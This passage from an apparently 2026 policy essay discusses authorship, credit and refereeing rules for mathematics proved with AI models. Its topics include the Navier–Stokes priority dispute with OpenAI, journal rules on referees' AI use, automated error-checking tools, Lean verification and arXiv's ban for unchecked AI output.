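Nearly all large publishers allow only people to be authors and require them to describe the model's part in the text. This rule gives readers someone to contact and requires no new system. Its weakness is that a list of publications shows names and titles but not AI-use statements, so a hiring committee would have to open each paper to learn that a model had proved the main theorem. Max Lieblich's proposal to list a model as co-author when its contribution is substantial would fix this, but the paper would then have an author who cannot be held accountable for it.

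A separate contribution record would also fix this. Alfes and colleagues want human contributions and responsibilities to be as transparent as possible, and a journal could ask for a few fixed entries: who or what found the main idea, who checked the proof, who wrote it up, and who answers for it. Since mathematicians don't say who did which part of a joint paper, the record could list the human authors as a single group and separate only their work from the model's. It would work only if people reported honestly and committees read it.

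Results could also be published as data, without named authors. Each record would give the model, the prompt, the date and a permanent identifier, and nobody would get personal credit. OpenAI describes its manuscripts as raw research data, which fits this approach. But the company would still get the publicity, and a reader who found a mistake would have no author to contact. A named contact would help, even if that person claimed no credit.

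The remaining proposal is to reserve authorship for people who understand the proof. This would reward the work of understanding, which is now scarce. It is also the hardest rule to apply, since understanding comes in degrees and can't be tested with a submission form. An editor could ask an author whose understanding is in doubt to give a seminar, but couldn't do this for every submission. The rule would also make people authors of theorems they didn't find, and two groups who mastered the same machine proof in the same month might dispute who had understood it first.

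The mildest of the 2026 cases is the October paper by the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, which refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems. According to Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it. It is hard to simplify a proof without understanding it, and the stronger result is partly their own discovery. They can also take responsibility for the paper. The proposals therefore differ only on how prominently the paper should mention the model.

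They differ much more over a typical manuscript from OpenAI's October release, or over the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which its human author released before he had mastered the surrounding mathematics.

| Rule | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | A typical OpenAI manuscript | The Riemann Hypothesis in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors only | The two authors, with the model described in the text | Whoever at OpenAI agrees to answer for it | Alpöge |
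| Contribution record | The model for the first proof, the two authors for the simpler and stronger one | The model for the proof, a person for the prompt and any editing | Alpöge and Claude for the proof, others for the shorter code |
| No named authors | Unnecessary, since people understand it | Only the model, prompt and date | The same, until someone can explain it |
| Authorship for those who understand | The two authors | Nobody at first | Nobody at first |

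These rules can work together. A result could appear without an author until somebody understands it well enough to sign a paper about it, and that paper could record who or what found the proof. A signature would still mean that the signer understands the result and is accountable for it, but would no longer imply that the signer had found a proof that came from a model.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

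None of these proposals would have prevented the most bitter argument over credit in 2026, which was mainly about whether a company had benefited from other people's unpublished work. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. The Euler equations are the same equations without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth a flow. In the "forced" version of either problem, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

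Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on such problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who later released the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarises and quotes Buckmaster's statement about the work. The pair used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex extensively, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. They then heard that word of a major result at Anthropic had reached OpenAI. They contacted OpenAI and learned that it had a team working on a related problem with a similar approach.

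Buckmaster asked when OpenAI had sent its first prompt. He writes that he got no direct answer for some time, and that the parties eventually agreed it had been sent within the previous few days, after information about his work had reached the company. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, or given it access to them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. As The Rundown AI notes, he wrote this before seeing OpenAI's proof, so he could not say whether the pair's drafts had contributed to it.

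OpenAI gives the following account. It began training a new internal model on 28 August. On 1 September its staff heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents solved the unforced Euler problem in about 50 hours, and the staff then moved their resources to Navier–Stokes. The model produced a Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the work began, and a Lean version followed 17 hours later. The proof covers the forced case, which counts as a solution under the official statement of the problem. On or after 6 September, OpenAI contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge, believing that the two had also solved Navier–Stokes, and learned that they had instead solved the forced Euler problem.

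Buckmaster announced the pair's results first, and OpenAI followed twelve hours later, on 8 September, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI recognised the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem and said it did not intend to claim the Millennium Prize.

Both sides agree that OpenAI began after hearing a rumour, but they disagree about what it contained. OpenAI says it heard only that two problems had been solved, whereas Buckmaster alleged that rumours of the pair's method had reached the company, as Scientific American reported. The difference matters because mathematicians have always been free to act on the encouraging news that a problem has been solved, but they must give credit if they learn how someone solved it. The European Mathematical Society's Code already requires authors to credit ideas they picked up in conversation.

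The drafts in Codex raise the separate question of whether the pair's work reached OpenAI's researchers or models. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of that work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says it is unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data derived from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI has also said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. That statement would cover the August breakthrough, but not the project's earlier months.

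OpenAI adds that its proof differs significantly from the pair's work, and that even the Euler results are different, since one is forced and the other unforced. Anyone can check this, because both sides have published. But the differences can't settle whether OpenAI used the drafts, because a model could absorb a promising direction from a draft and then develop it differently. Similarities wouldn't prove much either, since both teams relied heavily on a strategy of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine. An independent audit of the training data could provide better evidence. Until there is one, it seems right to say that nobody has shown that OpenAI used the drafts, and that OpenAI has not fully ruled it out.

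The two sides also describe the negotiations differently. OpenAI says it offered to release the results at the same time, to recognise the pair's priority in a joint announcement, and to let them see all its prompts and later the proof. According to Willison, the company offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to let him write a paper about its result, but refused to accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor. Both Buckmaster and Alpöge could have earned authorship of such a paper by understanding the proof and taking responsibility for it, and none of the proposals for authorship excludes a person because of their employer.

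Tao reported on his blog that on 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof that Navier–Stokes can break down with no outside force, again with heavy help from AI. The questions from September about the drafts remain open.

### Which rule covers a prompt that a company has seen?

No journal's rule on AI use would have decided this dispute. The London Mathematical Society requires authors to check a tool's terms, and Elsevier tells them to grant the provider no more rights than the service needs. These rules bind the author who pastes a draft into the tool. If the provider then learns from the draft, the journal can reprimand the author but has no authority over the company. The Leiden Declaration says that nobody should use material, which could include a draft, as training data without consent, but it is not binding.

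In practice, this depends on the user's contract with the company and the privacy settings the user has chosen. This is weak protection for a mathematician who doesn't yet know which of a hundred conversations contains the important idea.

The closest thing to a suitable rule appeared on 15 September, a week after the dispute became public. Alfes and colleagues proposed principles on unpublished ideas that cover anything a provider derives from a draft, by whatever technical route. A provider therefore could not avoid the rule by de-identifying a draft before training on it, and a company that could only call a draft's influence "unlikely" would not meet the standard. A university would have to write these proposals into a contract before anyone could enforce them.

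The day after the announcement, Tao said in remarks quoted by Willison that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort that overtakes the original project. He saw this as a reason for mathematicians to stop sharing promising directions. Clearer authorship rules wouldn't remove that incentive, but crediting the people who opened up a direction, and not just whoever finished first, might reduce it.

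### The recommendations of 29 September

On 21 September the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence announced that OpenAI's model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they set up an independent group instead. Its members are eight mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Melanie Matchett Wood, and the physicist Edward Witten. The group is hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, takes no payment from AI companies and has no power over their decisions.

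The group asked mathematicians for their views through an online form and received over 600 replies. Eight days after announcing its creation, it published recommendations for any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly. It says "a clear plurality of respondents" supported the recommendations.

The survey is useful evidence that many mathematicians cared about the question, but poor evidence of what the profession thinks. People chose whether to respond and had only about a week to do so, which favours those who follow such news and feel strongly about it. A plurality may also be well under half of the respondents. The group promised not to publish responses without permission, which protects people who fear offending a powerful company but prevents outsiders from checking how the group interpreted them. The survey also asked about only one situation, in which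 OpenAI had announced many results without details. A respondent who wanted those results out quickly may not have wanted the same procedure for every company and theorem. The recommendations should therefore be judged mainly on their merits and on the standing of the group's nine members.

They begin with a request that companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. The rest is for companies that do it anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it, that person should post a preprint, submit the paper to a journal and give talks, as usual. If nobody understands it yet, the company should release it promptly under a different procedure and support efforts to understand it. This comes close to combining two of the authorship proposals, since a result can become a normal paper only once somebody understands the proof.

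For results that nobody understands, the advisory group wants companies to search the literature and cite related ideas, even if the model rediscovered them on its own. Companies should also use a model to turn the raw output into a readable paper with a friendly introduction and precise statements. The group accepts that models may not meet human standards at either task, but says that companies must still do their best before mathematicians take over.

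Companies should also explain how they came to use AI on each problem. For Navier–Stokes, that would mean reporting the rumour, as OpenAI did. When companies release many results at once, they should say how they chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the model solves most of the problems it tries or one in a hundred.

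The group wants companies to fund the work of understanding without directing it. In its view, existing non-profit institutions should decide which projects get money, and the amount should reflect the importance and complexity of the results.

### What OpenAI did a week later

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the company had consulted the group and drawn on its advice. The company followed some of the recommendations fairly well and others hardly at all.

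| What the group asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| No tests of advanced problems on proprietary models | Continued them and defended the practice |
| Citations for related ideas | Promised better citations in future releases |
| Readable papers in the usual style | Promised better exposition in future releases |
| A scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository while exploring community-hosted alternatives |
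| Prompts, summarised reasoning, time and cost for every result | Gave prompts and summaries for ten results, and an average computing time for all |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Gave complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results |
| The number of failed attempts | Gave the number of problems attempted, about 4,000 |
| Money for human understanding, distributed by independent non-profits | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

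The 372 results amount to about 9% of the problems OpenAI tried, which Leech and colleagues contrast with the 45% success rate in an earlier announcement. OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the problems it tried, and special cases for another 27%. A 6% rate is still extraordinary for a list of major open problems, but readers could not have calculated it from the successes alone.

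A more serious shortfall is that the company published only ten sets of prompts. Under any system that records contributions, the prompt shows what the human contributed to the result. A prompt that only states the conjecture leaves the model to find almost all of the proof, while one that suggests a strategy may contain the main idea. For more than 97% of the results, readers have only the company's general statement that it used a single prompt.

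OpenAI defends testing internal models on mathematics as part of developing tools for scientists, and says it is working to release the model responsibly. Open problems have an advantage as tests because the model cannot have seen the answers in its training data. But this defence doesn't address the group's worry, reported by Constantin, that companies with private models will get ahead of everyone else and split mathematics into two tiers. Releasing the model would address that worry, at least for people who can afford access.

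The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) called the release "a demonstration of power" instead of scholarship, accused OpenAI of ignoring the advisory group's central premise, and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. The association is right that OpenAI disregarded the group's first request. But the group also asked companies that already have significant results to release them responsibly and as soon as possible, so it would not have wanted OpenAI to withhold the manuscripts. The better complaint is that the company did so little work on the papers before publishing them.

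It is also not always clear what OpenAI was vouching for. The manuscripts were at different stages of verification, and the company warned that some results without formal proofs "could have issues" (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). The paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release. In October, Leech and colleagues described both as unconfirmed. An error in either could invalidate the paper's proof. A human author who relied on two unchecked papers would normally be expected to check them or make the theorem conditional on them.

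### Who gets credit for revising the proofs?

On 24 October four mathematicians opened a shared repository for improving OpenAI's papers. In *oai-math-revised*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) explain that the original papers can be hard to understand and can have incomplete citations. They invite students, postdocs, professors and enthusiasts to revise the papers, and ask for volunteers to review the changes in particular fields. Johannes Schmitt, one of the four, also belonged to the working group behind the Leiden Declaration.

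The volunteers are doing much of what the advisory group asked companies to do before release. Some of this work needs people, because a specialist may recognise an idea that a model's literature search missed. But volunteers shouldn't have to fix problems that the company could have fixed with a few more hours of computing, and OpenAI could reasonably pay for the rest. The Simons Foundation's programme, which OpenAI helps to fund, could support this work without letting the company choose the projects.

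The repository also records contributions, almost as a side effect. GitHub stores each change with the account that made it, so a reader can see who rewrote a section and who added a reference. It is harder to see how much each change mattered, since a one-line citation that credits a central idea to the person who had it in 1987 can matter more than a ten-page rewrite that only makes the text more pleasant to read. A doctoral student who spends two months on one proof will also need something more recognisable than a list of changes when applying for jobs.

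After Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, John Morgan and Gang Tian published a book-length account of it under their own names, and the theorem was still credited to Perelman. Someone who thoroughly understands one of OpenAI's proofs could likewise sign a paper explaining it and state in the title or introduction that the model found the original. Signing would mean that they understand the proof and take responsibility for the new version. If they have also found a simpler argument or a stronger theorem, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams did, they should state exactly which part is their own.

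## May referees and editors use language models?

Most journals let authors use a proof from a model if they report doing so. Referees have much less freedom to use models. They judge a paper's correctness, novelty, importance and clarity, and a model could help with parts of this, such as finding a false step in a lemma, an older paper with the same theorem, or a letter used with two meanings. A model is less obviously useful for judging whether a result is interesting, because that depends on what other mathematicians want to understand, and editors choose referees partly for their taste.

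### What the rules allow

The London Mathematical Society treats uploading a manuscript under review to an AI tool, in any format, as misconduct. Referees may use a tool to improve the wording of a report they have already written, but they must enter only the report and must tell the editor. Editors may use one only to polish their own draft feedback. Even under this exception, the tool receives some of the paper's content, because a good report on a proof includes exactly which step fails and why.

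The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) describes a manuscript as the authors' privileged communication in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*. Editors and referees should not upload it to a system that cannot assure confidentiality unless the authors explicitly agree. According to ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers*, referees must also follow the journal's own policy or ask its permission, and should disclose what they used.

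Elsevier also cites confidentiality, but its ban is closer to that of the LMS. Under its *Generative AI policies for journals*, referees may use a model to improve a report's language and structure or to search the background literature, but only with "private" tools, which do not retain, share or learn from what people enter. Writing for Elsevier, Panda (2026) explains in *Using AI in peer review with confidence* that referees may not upload the manuscript to any tool, even a private one. Panda also tells referees to leave confidential manuscript content out of anything they ask a model to polish, so mathematics referees may be able to paste in little of their reports.

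Springer Nature is more permissive. Its *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* lets referees use secure or institution-approved tools, and "limited use of manuscript content" may be fine, depending on the tool's privacy settings. Referees may not delegate their judgement. Springer Nature also warns that some AI detectors keep uploaded text and train on it, so a referee who suspects that a model wrote a paper can't simply paste the paper into a detector.

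SIAM tells referees not to upload manuscripts to ChatGPT or similar tools, for confidentiality, according to BioRender's summary of its 2023 policy. The COPE statement that the American Mathematical Society (AMS) adopted concerns authors, so AMS referees seem to have to rely on general duties, such as the one in *AMS Reviewer Rights and Responsibilities* not to disclose that they are reviewing a paper. That duty doesn't settle whether a private tool is acceptable.

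Societies in two neighbouring fields have more permissive rules. The *Reviewing and Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* of INFORMS, an operations research society, lets a model help evaluate a manuscript if the system neither shares the content nor trains on it. The American Astronomical Society also bars tools that might train on uploads. Its *Guidelines for Use of AI and LLMs in Manuscript Refereeing* require the referee to read the whole paper and mark any suggestion that came directly from a model.

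| Rules | May a referee give the manuscript to a model? | Other permitted help |
|---|---|---|
| LMS | No | Polishing a finished report |
| Elsevier | No, even if the tool is private | Polishing the report; background literature search |
| Springer Nature | Limited content, in a secure or approved tool | Support that leaves the judgement to the referee |
| ICMJE | If confidentiality is assured or permission given | Depends on the journal |
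| AAS | Apparently, if the tool cannot train on it | Polishing the report; reviewing source code |
| INFORMS | If the tool neither shares nor trains on it | Help with the evaluation |

### Do the reasons support a ban?

Confidentiality matters more in mathematics than it did a few years ago, because the companies that provide the models now also prove theorems. A referee who pastes an unpublished argument into a chatbot may be giving it to a competitor of the author. The dispute over Buckmaster's drafts concerned material he had entered himself, but when a referee uploads a paper, the author hasn't chosen to share it with the company.

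Most of this risk disappears if the model runs on the referee's own computer, or under a contract that prevents the provider from keeping anything. Elsevier warns that paid versions are not always private, and it could still reasonably doubt that every referee will read the contract correctly. That is a reason for a publisher to name approved tools or provide one, and Elsevier says it is working on AI features for referees inside its own editorial system.

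If the paper is already on arXiv, uploading the same text reveals no new mathematics to the company that runs the model, but it may reveal that a particular journal is considering the paper. The AAS points out that the correspondence between referee, authors and editors also stays confidential. The submitted version may contain an argument that the public one lacks, and a model may comment on the wrong version. A careful referee could avoid most of these problems by giving the model only the arXiv version and not mentioning the journal, but the LMS rule makes no exception for this.

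Bias remains a problem even when the tool is private or the paper is public. AI reviewers have given papers lower ratings for disclosing that AI did the work. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, add that reviewers who all rely on a few models may come to share the same opinions. These problems are serious when a model judges whether a theorem deserves a leading journal, but minor when it objects that an inequality points the wrong way, because the referee can check the inequality.

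Human judgement is also noisy. At NeurIPS 2021, a machine-learning conference, two committees independently judged the same sample of papers and disagreed about 23% of them. With an acceptance rate of 22.7%, two committees that accepted papers at random would have disagreed about

$$2 \times 0.227 \times 0.773 \approx 35\%.$$

The committees did better than chance, but by less than authors would hope. Mathematicians may agree more readily about proofs, but they have no comparable standard for judging importance.

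The worry about lost judgement also applies in both cases. A referee who forwards a model's report gives the editor nothing the editor couldn't have obtained alone. The detection company Pangram estimated that models wrote 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews in full, against the conference's rules. Jayaram and colleagues describe a subtler failure, in which a referee hides her use of a model and then defends the model's mistaken objection to protect her reputation.

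But a referee who has read the paper, formed an opinion and then asked a model to look for errors in Lemma 3 hasn't given up her judgement. The AAS duty to read everything addresses the problem more directly than a ban on uploading. If the tool is private or the paper is already public, the remaining reasons are better arguments for conditions on use than for a complete ban. The LMS can reply that a simple ban is easier to follow, and that an editor can't verify whether a referee read the paper first. That is true, but an editor can't verify whether a referee uploaded the paper either.

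### How well do models find errors?

The case for permitting AI rests partly on referees' workload. Submissions are rising, and flawed papers written with AI can look sound on a quick read. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a set of tests for finding errors in mathematics papers, notes that some AI results come with a formal proof or a construction that others can test, but most model-written mathematics does not.

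Asking a model the same question repeatedly is a poor way to check a long paper. Suppose each run lists ten possible errors and has a 10% chance of including the critical one. After ten independent runs, the chance that at least one has found it is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, and the referee has around 100 objections to read. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) instead divides the paper into themes and gives the difficult parts more computing time. Separate agents examine each part with the whole paper as context. A final agent then merges their reports, removes duplicates and searches the web to check for invented theorems or references.

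Jayaram and colleagues tested PAT on 26 mathematics and computer science papers containing 29 known errors in equations or proofs, all serious enough for a correction or retraction. A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors, and PAT found 89.7% (26 of 29). In a paper on Banach spaces, Gemini accepted a false claim when given the single request, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. The results are impressive, but the test was small and run by the tool's developers. The errors were also public, so some may have been in the model's training data. The test did not measure how often PAT objects to something correct, which a referee also needs to know.

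In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on real papers with inserted errors and on clean copies of the same papers. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, and objections to the mathematics were the main source of false positives. The test papers came from fields such as astrophysics and machine learning, so the rate for pure mathematics could differ.

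Even a fairly low rate of false alarms creates plenty of work. If six of 100 papers contain a major error, a checker that catches 90% of the flawed papers and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones will flag about 15, only about five of them flawed. Somebody has to read the other ten closely enough to clear them, and an editor who rejected every flagged paper would mostly be rejecting sound ones.

Running a model privately may make this worse. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tests three open models on articles from eight journals. All three reported "clear errors" in most of the articles, and one in almost every article. The models are small by current standards, and better ones are available. But a referee who chooses the safest option for confidentiality, a modest model on her own machine, may get the least reliable advice.

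### Trials with authors

The trials closest to mathematics offered authors AI checks before submission and did not show the results to referees. The first was at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Authors could opt in by 1 November 2025 to receive a report from an early version of PAT, designed to look for logical errors in proofs. STOC's *Experimental Program* promised that nobody would store the papers or train on them, and that the programme committee would not see the reports. It also warned that the model lacked knowledge of standard or "folklore" results and might flag a proof that relied on one.

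Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025) report in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* that more than 80% of submitted papers had been opted in to the tool's trial by the end. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, ran a similar trial from 14 to 26 January 2026, with about 4,500 papers and an average wait of about half an hour. Jayaram and colleagues report both surveys.

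| Authors' answers | STOC (124 replies) | ICML (733 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Feedback mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Found a theoretical gap that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |

The last row is the best evidence that the checks were worthwhile. One STOC author had to add seven or eight pages after the tool found a bug that had gone unnoticed for months. In *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues suggest that the ICML figure, which covers only papers containing theory, is higher because ICML authors may be less rigorous about proofs.

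The survey results call for some caution. Only a minority of the ICML authors replied, and satisfied users may have been more likely to do so. The retrospective reports 869 ICML replies, with 73.3% of respondents finding the feedback very or mostly helpful, whereas the later paper reports 733 replies and 90.7%. Neither explains the difference. Almost all of the STOC respondents wanted to use the tool again, although nearly half did not rate its feedback as even mostly factual. Authors can quickly dismiss a bad objection to their own proof, but a referee would need longer to do so, and an editor longer still.

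Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol to look for counterexamples to the central results of mathematics preprints on arXiv. Gehrunger writes in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the model reported major errors in about 6% of 656 papers posted from January 2025 to July 2026. It reported them in only two of 137 papers (1.5%) from August and September 2026, compared with the eight expected at the earlier rate. Gehrunger thinks some authors were already running such checks before posting, but he also says that errors in AI-generated arguments may be harder for a model to find. His method would miss a broken proof of a true theorem, because a true theorem has no counterexample.

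He recommends an AI check before posting. One reader replied that you could "get buckmastered", and another thought mathematicians should refuse to use the companies' models. A journal that permits AI checks should therefore probably not require referees to run them.

AAAI-26, a general AI conference, tried a version of this at the refereeing stage by adding a clearly labelled AI review to every main-track submission. A mathematics journal could be more cautious by asking for the authors' consent at submission, running the check on a private system, and showing the objections to the referee only after she has sent a first report. This would satisfy the ICMJE's condition on permission and protect her independent opinion. The STOC trial suggests that many authors would agree, though they might hesitate more if the referee could see the results.

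### Papers that rest on code or a formal proof

Journals already accept some papers whose proofs nobody has read in full. For computer-aided proofs, the London Mathematical Society asks for "transparent surveyable code", so that an interested reader can readily check that it does essentially what the authors claim. It also asks authors to limit errors such as rounding errors. The American Mathematical Society adds that code repositories should be stable in the long term, and that authors may need to publish the source code of custom programs.

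A model could help with the line-by-line check that LMS reviewers may skip, and the AAS gives reviewing source code as an example of acceptable use. But an LMS referee who gave a model the code submitted with a manuscript would probably break the rule on uploads, even if the authors had already made it public.

A formal proof relieves referees of more work than ordinary code does. Fukui submitted a long paper to a number theory journal in 2026, and the reviewer declined to look for the error, explaining that claimed proofs of that problem almost always contain a subtle one and that few specialists would agree to search for it. Fukui then spent months formalising the argument with AI coding agents, and the proof assistant showed exactly where the proof failed, without a referee having to spend a month looking.

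Someone still has to establish what the computer checked, as Buzzard's tests require. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* starts with mechanical tests. The code should sit in a project that records the versions of Lean and its libraries, so that other people can build it, and the build must include the file with the main theorem. Lean can then list the axioms the proof uses, and there should be none beyond the three standard ones. The list exposes a common shortcut, the command `sorry`, which lets an author skip a proof and shows up as an extra axiom.

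The meaning of the statement is harder to check. An author can define a complicated statement, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it, even though it is a different statement. Lean even allows people to redefine the natural numbers. Honest mistakes can have the same effect. Suppose a paper claims that every "balanced" graph has a certain property, but the formal definition accidentally imposes two conditions that no graph can meet together. Lean will correctly accept the formal theorem, because a claim about every member of an empty collection is true, but the theorem the paper intended will remain unproved.

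Mathlib's maintainers have checked its formal statements of some famous problems. For other theorems, a Lean expert has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim, even when the statement is short. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a benchmark of 68 problems, for which Epoch AI had AI formalise 18 fairly simple statements. These passed an initial review, but Epoch AI warned that its staff were not Lean experts and that errors might remain. A journal that receives a formal proof may therefore need one referee who reads Lean and another who knows the subject well enough to decide whether the theorem is new and worth publishing.

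## How do arXiv, conferences and journals enforce their rules?

arXiv's moderators see most mathematics papers before any referee does, but they check only that a submission is scholarly work of some interest and in the right category. About 300 volunteers do this, according to Cutts (2026) in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*. In September 2026 arXiv received 40,363 submissions, or about 135 per moderator. Nobody can check proofs at that rate, since a referee may spend weeks on one paper, so arXiv punishes faults that a moderator can see on the page.

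arXiv requires authors to report any significant use of a language model. It also holds everyone who signs a paper responsible for its contents, however they produced them. In May 2026 it announced a penalty for authors who plainly hadn't looked at what a model wrote for them.

### The one-year ban

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the penalty on X. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports his reasoning that readers can't trust anything in a paper if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors didn't check a model's output. Such evidence includes hallucinated references and remarks from the model that the authors forgot to delete, such as an offer to revise a 200-word summary or a note telling the author to replace a table's illustrative numbers with real ones.

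According to The Next Web, an arXiv moderator finds the evidence, the section chair confirms it, and the author can appeal. Authors who lose are banned for a year. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) in July that a detection algorithm flags some suspect papers before release and that readers can file complaints about papers it misses. A flag is only a reason to check the paper. The proof of carelessness has to be in the text, which gives authors some protection against false alarms.

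Moderators still have to be careful with mathematics papers, because mathematicians cite sources that are hard to find, such as lecture notes from 1974, a private letter, or a paper "in preparation" that never appeared. These references are not hallucinations, and the appeal matters most for authors who cite them.

Dietterich said in May that, after the year, an author's further submissions would first have to be accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue. In Sigurðsson's milder version, the author asks for reinstatement, and arXiv requires peer-reviewed work only "in a number of cases", depending on what the author did. It usually drops the condition after three peer-reviewed papers.

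Even the milder version is harder on mathematicians than on computer scientists. STOC set a deadline of 2 November 2026 for its next conference and promised decisions by 1 February. A mathematics journal can easily take a year to decide, so a mathematician who needs three acceptances may still be unable to post preprints freely long after the ban ends. The condition also leaves the checking to referees, who have to read papers by people known to have submitted unchecked work.

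### Co-authors

arXiv normally holds all the authors of a paper jointly responsible. Suppose three mathematicians write a paper, and on the last evening one of them asks a model to complete the bibliography. It invents an article and the other two don't look. They have done nothing dishonest, and they may have supplied all the mathematics, but they risk the same year's ban.

There is a decent case for punishing all three coauthors. Any of them could have caught the mistake, since looking up thirty references takes an hour or two and no special expertise. Mathematicians also accept responsibility for all of a joint paper. If arXiv punished only the person who typed the prompt, the others would be better off not asking whether a model was used.

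A one-year ban does more harm to a postdoc who is applying for jobs that autumn than to a professor with a permanent post, who can wait. A shorter ban for co-authors who had no part in the careless step would be fairer, as long as the authors agree about who did what.

Joint responsibility applies only to people who consented to the paper. Sigurðsson calls adding someone without their knowledge major misconduct, and arXiv would generally refer such cases to the institutions concerned. If someone posted a paper without clearance from a physics collaboration with thousands of members, arXiv would leave the collaboration to identify and punish that person, though it might suspend them too. It has had several such cases, including papers by complete outsiders who listed a collaboration as an author. A mathematician who agreed to be an author but never saw the final version falls somewhere between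 consenting and not consenting, and would have to argue that on appeal.

### What the ban misses

arXiv includes "errors" and "mistakes" among the faults it attributes to careless use of models, so a false lemma could in principle count as one. But mathematicians published false lemmas by accident long before they had models, so a reversed inequality doesn't show that a model wrote it, let alone that nobody checked it.

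Moderators aren't referees. They can confirm an invented reference in a few minutes, but might need a month to find a false step in a proof. An author whose main theorem is correct and verified in Lean therefore risks a year's ban if a model added one invented reference while formatting the bibliography. Someone who submits forty pages of fluent text without reading it, with perfect references and a false step in the proof, risks almost nothing until a specialist finds the error. This disparity is hard to avoid, and it means that the absence of a ban is little evidence that a proof is right.

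Careless authors may also learn to remove the evidence by having a second model look up every reference and delete stray remarks, still without reading the proof. So far, though, invented references seem to be getting more common. According to The Next Web, a study in The Lancet of 2.5 million biomedical papers found at least one fabricated reference in one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Mathematics may differ, but there is no obvious reason to expect a decline there.

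Enforcement also misses authors who check everything but hide the model's part in the work. They break arXiv's disclosure rule and leave no trace. More than half of the papers in De Bie's count had no AI-use statement, and a moderator has no practical way to tell which of them needed one.

### Can arXiv enforce it?

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, supports the ban's aim but doubts that the ban can work at scale. He cites a study by Zhao and colleagues that found nearly 150,000 hallucinated references in papers posted to four preprint servers in 2025. By their estimate, thousands of papers with such references will appear on arXiv every year. Staff have to judge each case and answer appeals. If each case took two hours, 3,000 cases a year would take 6,000 hours, the work of more than three full-time staff.

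arXiv could act on only some of the cases, but Richardson points out that authors then have little reason to worry. If it banned the authors of 100 papers out of 3,000, the risk would be about 3%. For a mathematician with a reputation, 3% might be enough to prompt an hour spent on the references. It would hardly trouble a paper mill, a business that produces papers for sale.

Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomes the ban because research has many rules and few ways of enforcing them. She thinks it is aimed mainly at paper mills, not legitimate authors. That may be the aim, but a ban can hurt people with careers to protect more than it hurts mills, which can submit under another name. Switching names has become harder since January 2026, when arXiv began requiring first-time submitters to get an endorsement from an established author.

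The number of bans would show which of them is closer to the truth, but neither Times Higher Education in May nor CERN Courier in July reported it. Sigurðsson said that rejection rates had risen and that the number of papers held for closer review had risen faster, which put "a major strain" on staff and volunteers. He also said that detection tools don't stay useful for long, because models improve and authors adapt. arXiv could help by publishing each year how many authors it had suspended, why, and how many appeals had succeeded, without naming anyone.

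### Two submissions a month

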